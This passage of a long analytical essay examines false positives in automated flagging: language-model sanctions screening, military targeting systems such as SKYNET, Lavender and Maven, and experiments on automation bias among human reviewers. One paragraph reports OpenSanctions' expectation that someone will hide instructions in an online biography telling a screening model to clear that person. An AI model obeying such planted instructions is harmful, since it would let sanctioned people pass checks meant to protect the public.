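The 92 percent figure could mislead someone planning for a real bank, because half the pairs in the test were true matches. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 2 are right, and a language model removes 92 percent of the false ones without losing either true match. Thousands of customers would avoid a delay, but about 800 false alerts would remain, making up 99.75 percent of the queue.

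Allen and Hatfield also left personal names out of the test because OFAC lists so many phonetic spellings of them. They chose organizations and addresses from ten countries whose languages they could check, all in Western Europe, North America and Australasia. They warn that tidying up spellings works less well for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi. The Bank of Scotland customer's name posed the type of spelling problem they excluded.

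In the test, models judged whether two strings meant the same name or address, and identical strings counted as a match. A model that answered perfectly would therefore have flagged Ramirez too, because it would have compared "Sergio Ramirez" with "Sergio Ramirez". It could have cleared him only if someone had also given it the dates of birth, which a simple rule can compare just as well.

A test of this size also could not show how a model would perform against a whole list. It contained 1,378 pairs that did not match, so by the rule of thumb for trials without errors, even a perfect result would show only that the model wrongly matches fewer than about 1 pair in 460. At an error rate of one in a million, the imaginary bank with a million customers still received 20,000 false alerts. Most pairs on a real list are much easier than the near misses, but a bank would need a far larger trial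 to find out how often its model fails on those easier pairs.

The variants may also have been unusually easy for language models to match. Allen and Hatfield kept GPT-4o out of the main comparison so that no model would be tested on variants it had generated, but models trained on much of the same text may tend to treat similar variants as plausible. A sanctioned company trying to avoid detection may choose a less predictable name.

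### When review becomes cheap

OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned people and politicians, already uses language models to decide whether records from different lists describe the same person. According to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (May 2026), ordinary name matching first proposes a pair of records. One model then decides whether they match, and a second checks for reasons that decision might be wrong. If the models disagree, a person decides.

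The models can use details that a name score ignores. Two Austrian records scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity, but one described a deputy councillor in the village of Schlins and the other a deputy councillor in Schruns. The model correctly treated them as different people. The models also make mistakes that a person would not, and some had trouble allowing for a defence minister later becoming prime minister.

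OpenSanctions used to check uncertain pairs by hand, so it left most of the less obvious ones unchecked. It can now examine many more. According to the post, the wider lesson for banks is that false positives "become cheap if a human never has to read them".

The wages of the analysts who review alerts have been one of the few reasons for a bank to limit the number of alerts. If a model can review alerts for almost nothing, the bank can lower its matching threshold, add more lists and screen its customers more often. Automated review could help customers as well as regulators. A good model with a full file might have matched the Bank of Scotland customer despite the spelling, and cleared Ramirez by his date of birth.

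But a model with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it handles more alerts. Suppose a bank's analysts review 10,000 false alerts a year and wrongly block 1 percent of the customers, or 100 people. If the bank switches to a model that wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent, but also widens its screening to a million false alerts a year, it wrongly blocks 1,000 people.

The material the model reads also creates risks. OpenSanctions warns that banks' internal notes contain opinions and prejudices that were never meant as evidence of identity. It also expects that someone will eventually hide instructions in an official online biography telling a model to clear that person. OpenSanctions links its records to their sources so that people can later check how a decision was reached.

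A bank could audit its model by having analysts investigate a random sample of the alerts the model cleared and another of the customers it blocked. Analysts would find missed matches in the first sample, for which OFSI can fine the bank. The second would show which people were wrongly matched, like Ramirez, but a bank that only wants to avoid fines has little reason to pay for that check.

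## What leaks, interviews and strike investigations show about machine-selected targets

Someone an army kills by mistake cannot contest the error, as a wrongly blocked bank customer can by showing a passport. The army usually holds most of the evidence about why it struck, and no armed force has published an error rate for a system that helps it choose targets. The public evidence comes from leaked documents, officers who spoke to reporters anonymously, and investigators who collect photographs and witness accounts after a strike.

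Leaks, interviews and strike investigations are weaker evidence than the records behind the welfare and banking cases. A leaked slide may describe an experiment that nobody put into use. An anonymous officer may have seen only one unit's work, or may prefer to blame a machine. Outside investigators can often establish who died, but they seldom learn what the planners saw on their screens.

People also disagree about whether the dead were fighters. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in 2025 that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters in Gaza as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted some 53,000 dead, while Israeli officials had publicly claimed to have killed up to 20,000 fighters. The Israeli military disputed the report's figures. In a 2019 Intercept article on American strikes in Somalia, Hina Shamsi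 of the American Civil Liberties Union called the military's dismissals of civilian casualty reports "themselves not credible". Without an agreed list of who was a fighter, nobody can count how many of a targeting system's flags were right, as HMRC could with its own.

### Phone records in Pakistan

In May 2015 The Intercept published slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides, from about 2012, described SKYNET, a program that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. The records contained metadata, such as which phones had called each other, when and from where, but not the conversations. The software calculated more than 80 features for each phone, including overnight trips, visits to airports and how often the owner swapped SIM cards.

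Analysts had data on seven known couriers and treated 100,000 other phone users, chosen at random, as non-members. They trained a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many simple decision trees, on six of the couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other users. A version also trained on suspects named in the agency's intelligence reports wrongly flagged 0.008 percent.

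Both rates sound tiny. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but 1,000 among the 55 million users is probably a high estimate.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

If there were 100 couriers instead of 1,000, about 1 percent of the people flagged by even the better version would be couriers. Some critics' count of 15,000 false flags for that version is too high because they applied the rate to all 192 million Pakistanis instead of the 55 million whose records the agency analyzed.

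In 2016 an article in Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. It quoted Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who thought the agency's accuracy estimates were far too optimistic. He warned that they would be worthless if the analysts had tested the model on the records used to train it. Holding back the seventh courier for testing answers that objection, but seven couriers are too few for a precise estimate. Finding four of the seven is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent.

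The article also criticized the choice of non-members. The seven couriers came from a known network, while the 100,000 others were strangers picked at random from across the country. A model could separate the two groups by the couriers' links to one another and still miss a courier from a different network, or flag the relatives and shopkeepers couriers often called.

Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that nothing in the slides showed that anyone had died because SKYNET flagged them. The death toll is also too low for the United States to have attacked everyone on a list of 99,000. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by all American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 onward. But officials did use metadata to choose targets. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata."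 The slides don't show whether SKYNET's scores contributed to any of those decisions.

The leaked slides show one clear mistake. The model gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and a slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and often travelled to meet militants. His movements probably resembled a courier's, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to visit many of the same people and places. More phone records would not have helped the model much, but any analyst could have looked up his job.

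### How Lavender marked people in Gaza

Much more is known about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Nearly all of it comes from an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian published an article the same day, but it drew on the same six interviews, so it does not independently confirm the officers' accounts.

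According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers trained it on data about people the military already believed were members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then looked for similar characteristics in everyone else and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, lists features such a system might use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

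If Lavender used such features, the war would have made them less reliable. Bombing and evacuation orders forced most of Gaza's people from their homes within weeks, and many lost, lent or replaced their phones. One officer said phones changed hands all the time and nobody could fully rely on the automatic link between a number and a person.

Before the war, the military had reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders, and analysts checked each case at length. After the Hamas attack of October 7, it extended the policy to every member of the armed wings, far more people than analysts could investigate by hand. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, and officers then briefly checked each name. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human".

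At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The officers said the check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings had no women. It could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. Most of the people wrongly marked were probably men, and even if half had been women, removing them would only have doubled the odds that a remaining name was right.

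The officers also said that the military often struck junior suspects at home, at night, and that in the first weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. Misidentifying one person could therefore kill a whole family. The military denied such a policy and said that it weighed the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

### Ten percent of the people marked

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. The military then allowed officers to rely on the list. The "10 percent error" often reported for Lavender comes from this check. It must mean that a tenth of the people marked were not militants, rather than that a tenth of Gaza's non-militants were marked, because that would be about 227,000 people, six times as many as were on the whole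 list.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly marked | 10% of 37,000 | 3,700 |
| False-positive rate, all residents | 3,700 out of 2.27 million | 0.16% |
| False-positive rate, adult men only | 3,700 out of about 570,000 | 0.65% |

The same result could therefore be reported as Lavender wrongly marking 1 resident in 600, or as 1 in 10 of the people it marked not being a militant. Lavender's false-positive rate was slightly lower than the 0.18 percent of SKYNET's weaker version. Its precision was much higher mainly because militants made up over 1 percent of Gaza's population, while couriers were a tiny fraction of Pakistan's.

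The figure of 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 2,500 and 5,000. The staff who checked the sample probably also relied on some of the intelligence that had produced the scores, so an error in that intelligence could have made both the scores and the check wrong. They checked the list once, early in the war, when the definition and the threshold were still changing.

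### Who counted as an operative

The officers said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on the military's threshold and its definition of a Hamas operative. At times the military used a broader definition, and the system began marking police officers and civil defence workers, whom the law of war normally protects as civilians. One officer objected that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them. The system also wrongly marked militants' relatives and men who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

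An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as examples in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer there reported to people in Hamas and had their numbers in his phone. A model trained on such examples will pick out people connected to Hamas, many of whom never carried a weapon for it.

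A broad definition of an operative also counts some errors as correct. Suppose that 4,000 of the 37,000 people marked were police and civil defence workers. If staff counted these workers as operatives, they would report a precision of 90 percent, with 3,700 people wrongly marked. If they counted only members of the armed wings, the same list would have a precision of 79 percent, with 7,700 people wrongly marked.

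The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The first part of the denial is hard to accept as it stands. The Guardian found a recording of an early 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas from known ones, said the military had done so in Gaza in 2021, and stressed that people made the decisions. The rest of the denial is harder to judge, because the officers did not claim that Lavender ordered strikes either. They said that a database entry became a target after 20 seconds, while the military said that an independent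 examination was required. No published document shows which account is right, or how often each one is.

### The school in Minab

Targeting systems also select buildings. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's figure of 157. Totals elsewhere range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

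The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. It later became a school, with a new wall and a separate entrance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry, and the imagery they relied on was seven years old.

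The fault affected more than one building. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, according to The New York Times (2026).

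Fast target selection makes old records more dangerous. The Decoder cites reports that American forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. If half a percent of the entries behind those strikes had been out of date, about 15 of the sites hit would have been misidentified in the database. A slower campaign with the same database would have hit fewer such sites and left more time to catch the other errors.

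### People, software and blame

Many people suspected from the start that AI was involved. The American military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI. The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that it helped identify points of interest and did not directly create targets.

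In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that the United States had built over decades. Reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but nobody knew whether they had. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings could have found the school.

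In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan, the review found that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The review blamed people for relying too much on AI, although Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, says Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

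According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of the American reporting, some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had relied too heavily on Maven by expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

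If both accounts are right, the staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the site was still military. But if Maven did not check how old its records were, the lack of a warning was no better evidence of this than a claimant's failure to answer a Robodebt letter was of a debt.

The March and September reports therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the database entry and failed to update it, and the strike on the school did not require an AI system to misread anything. But the software seems to have passed the old entry on as a recommendation, and some of the people who should have checked it thought the software had already done so. The September report deserves more weight because its sources took part in the review, though they too were anonymous. Neither report shows whether planners without Maven would have found the school. Jack Shanahan,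 the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Official findings and new procedures

The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after November 3 at the earliest. It was still unpublished on October 23, according to EconoTimes. The United Nations mission has gone further than any American body, citing grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Admiral Brad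 Cooper, who leads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The military has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, again drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Planners also use more public information and must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorizes a strike.

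These new flags protect people, so missing one does more harm than raising a false one, the reverse of the usual case. A false alarm about a real naval base takes some of an analyst's time, while a missed school can lead to more than a hundred deaths, so the military can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. But it needs people to investigate them. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The wider Pentagon program behind such teams had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the administration ended the program in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

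Maven still cannot correct the official target database. If it detects that a barracks has become a clinic, a person has to change the entry, and until then any other system that reads the database will keep treating the clinic as a barracks. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 had the same problem.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Even a full report on Minab could not show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians in general, because it is a single case. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has tried to test this for Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published with The Intercept in November, compares the two years before Maven's software arrived there with the two years after. A book by the journalist Katrina Manson dates the arrival to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed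 by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

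The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. Only about nine of the earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in four. One or two strikes with many victims could also shift the average number of deaths.

Other changes at about the same time could each have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths, even without AI. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted the requirement that forces be nearly certain a strike would harm no civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded American special forces in Africa until that June, told The Intercept that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve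 strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

The looser rules also took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under them. The study cannot separate the effects of Maven from those of the looser rules. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, and he does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. The figures support his conclusion, but they are also compatible with Maven having made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules made it more dangerous.

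Maven could have increased the number of strikes by working as intended, since its goals included finding more targets and finding them faster. According to Manson's book, Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. It is also unclear whether the models missed most objects or whether most of their detections were wrong.

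Better detection would not necessarily have protected civilians, because an image model can find a vehicle near a raid but cannot determine who is driving it or why. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The three men inside were, according to the survivor, farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

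Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in wartime. The claim may be true, but any evidence that could test it is in classified records.

### Strikes that nobody can trace to a machine

A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, but the American military says it cannot always tell which strikes used AI. On the night of February 2, 2024, it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said afterwards that machine learning had helped identify targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few meters away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence.

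When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI "at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had no way of knowing whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the first is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, since the investigators may have found no sign of it because nobody had recorded its use. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that investigated the technology used to choose the target.

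Without a record of which system proposed each target, the military cannot count how many of a system's proposals were wrong or learn from those mistakes, even if it investigates every death honestly. Keeping that record would not be difficult. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Project Maven, already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. Planners could copy that notice into the file for each strike, along with the age of the images and the name of the person who last checked them.

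The need for such records is growing with the number of decisions. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. He also said that a team of 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000 who selected targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people divided 1,000 decisions among themselves and reviewed them in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

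International rules may not require any of this. In November 2026, governments met at the United Nations to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion covers only a system that both selects a target and strikes it. Maven selects targets but leaves the strike to people, so a treaty with that definition would not apply to it, however briefly those people reviewed the targets.

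## Experiments on people who review machine flags

Agencies and armed forces usually defend machine flags by pointing out that a person checks each one before anyone acts. Where members are rare, that person has to be very accurate. The classifier with 8 percent precision described earlier produced 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones. If a reviewer confirms 95 percent of the true flags and rejects half of the false ones, 855 members and 4,995 non-members remain, so 85 percent of the people the agency then harms don't belong to the category. To reach 90 percent precision, the reviewer would have to reject about 99 percent of the false flags.

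### Measuring automation bias

A reviewer who agrees with 95 percent of flags may be doing the job well if 95 percent of the flags are right. So to detect automation bias, researchers plant errors in the machine's output and compare people who see those errors with people who get correct advice or none. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as by confirming a false fraud flag, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated records made an error of omission.

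In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid. They told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a false prompt to act, which the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

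Experts make such errors too. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 40 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers gave the correct grade 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

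Other experiments compare responses to advice from a machine with responses to the same advice from a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three of these in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and found no extra deference to the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether they thought it came from a person or an AI system. These results offer limited reassurance, because officials who defer equally to machines and colleagues can still stop a claimant's benefit because of a wrong flag.

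### Friend or foe in ten seconds

The largest experiment on a military task surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) asked people to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and identified each one. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

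People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. That figure understates the influence of the advice, since people have little reason to switch when the recommendation matches their answer. If the advice was wrong half the time, it differed from their answer in half the rounds, however good they were at the task, and they switched in up to 46 percent of those rounds.

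People with a moderate background in AI switched most often after advice from an algorithm, 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces overconfidence. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by less than 2 percentage points. If that carries over to real systems, a label warning officers that a tool is experimental won't make them much more careful.

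Switching is a poor measure of bias, however, because the main results combine people who dropped a right answer with people who corrected a wrong one. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would average 2.5, and people who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice from almost anyone. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but training should matter. People with perfect practice scores switched 18 percent of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with over 25 percent for people who got every practice round wrong.

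### Caseworkers at their own desks

Automation bias looks weaker among professionals doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. But the mammogram readers showed the bias despite their expertise, so expertise alone is not enough to prevent it.

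Staff on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some displayed scores wrong, which provided an unusually good test of whether staff would follow them. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were faulty and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had information besides the score, since they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history.

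The best recent field experiment also concerns child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, that gave some workers an algorithm's support while they decided whom to investigate. Child injury admissions fell by 21 percent. Workers shifted investigations toward children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and simulations suggested that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial is strong evidence that a score can help officials decide whom to investigate, but weaker evidence about a fraud flag that stops a payment, because in the trial an investigation still came before any finding against a family.

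*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) comes closer to the daily work of clearing flags, although the worst outcome of a mistake was a bad advertisement. Five reviewers checked product videos with findings from AI judges in view, and they accepted 75 percent of the findings that a product looked wrong. When reviewers marked videos with the findings hidden, their marks supported only 46 percent of such findings. If those blind marks are right and the two sets of videos are comparable, the reviewers accepted more than half of the false flags. The findings may also have helped them notice real defects they would otherwise have missed.

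The same reviewers rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation, so they could overrule a judge. Perhaps this was easier when they could hear for themselves that a word was fine.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

A reviewer who often disagrees with the machine can still make its decisions worse. In a 2023 study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less than the other judges to striking events.

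*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen had laypeople read pretrial case files with or without a risk score. Participants who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but less accurate ones than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review as a permanent safeguard, because as classifiers improve, a reviewer who reads only the file the classifier used will increasingly replace right answers with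 wrong ones.

### Searching for something rare

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time looking at images with nothing to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how the rarity of targets affects people's searches. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, volunteers searching pictures of jumbled objects missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did. Researchers have also found this pattern, called the low-prevalence effect, in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

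Psychologists offer several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. Their attention also wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

True matches are the rare targets in a bank's sanctions queue. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts are true matches. An analyst who missed targets at the laboratory rate of 30 percent would clear 3 of those 10. If half the queue were genuine, the same analyst would miss fewer than 1 in 10. Clearing alerts becomes a habit, which is bad for enforcement but fairly good for innocent customers, because a reviewer who expects every alert to be false will seldom confirm one by mistake.

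The same habit can also lead officers to miss wrong names on a target list, because wrong names are rare if, as the officers believe, 90 percent of the list is right. Untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of the items they are searching for when those items appear in a tenth of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. At that rate, officers would miss 40 of every 100 wrong names even if they had everything they needed to spot them, which Lavender's 20-second checks evidently did not provide.

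When most flags are false, automation bias pushes a reviewer to confirm them, while the low-prevalence effect pushes the reviewer to dismiss them. When most flags are right, or the reviewer thinks they are, both effects push toward confirming. Feedback probably determines which habit forms. A bank analyst clears false alerts all day and knows that most alerts are false. A benefits officer who confirms a false fraud flag may never hear of the claimant again, and can keep believing that the flags are good even when most are wrong. Results from picture searches may not apply to case files, since a caseworker weighs evidence as well as looking for it. It would be better to test real caseworkers on long queues with different shares of false flags, but nobody seems to have done this.

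The effect has been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. It used short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. Rewards can help, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had more influence when the two conflicted.

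An agency could copy the bursts by planting known cases in the queue. Planted true matches would make reviewers more willing to confirm a flag, so more innocent people would suffer, while planted false flags would make them more willing to reject one.

### When reviewers do correct machines

Reviews of machine flags have worked best when they used independent evidence. The hotline staff in Allegheny County and the successful minority of bail judges both seem to have drawn on information the algorithm lacked. HMRC's payroll check worked too, because it did not depend on flight records. An officer who sees only the score and the data behind it is more likely to repeat the classifier's mistake.

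Asking reviewers to judge the case before they see the flag also helps, but only somewhat. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first, and many still changed their answers to match the advice. The method also lets the agency compare a reviewer's two answers and see how much the flag changed their judgment.

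Holding reviewers accountable can help, depending on what they are accountable for. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring reviewers to give reasons could work similarly, but many offices require them only from those who disagree with the machine, which makes agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends requiring written reasons for agreement too, auditing a sample of agreements, and setting workloads that leave time to think.

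Most of this requires more time, but more time alone does little, judging by visual search experiments in which slowing people's responses did not help. An official who has an hour to review a flag but nothing new to read may just become more confident that the flag is right.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorizes with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the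 machine produces. European regulators say in their guidance that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

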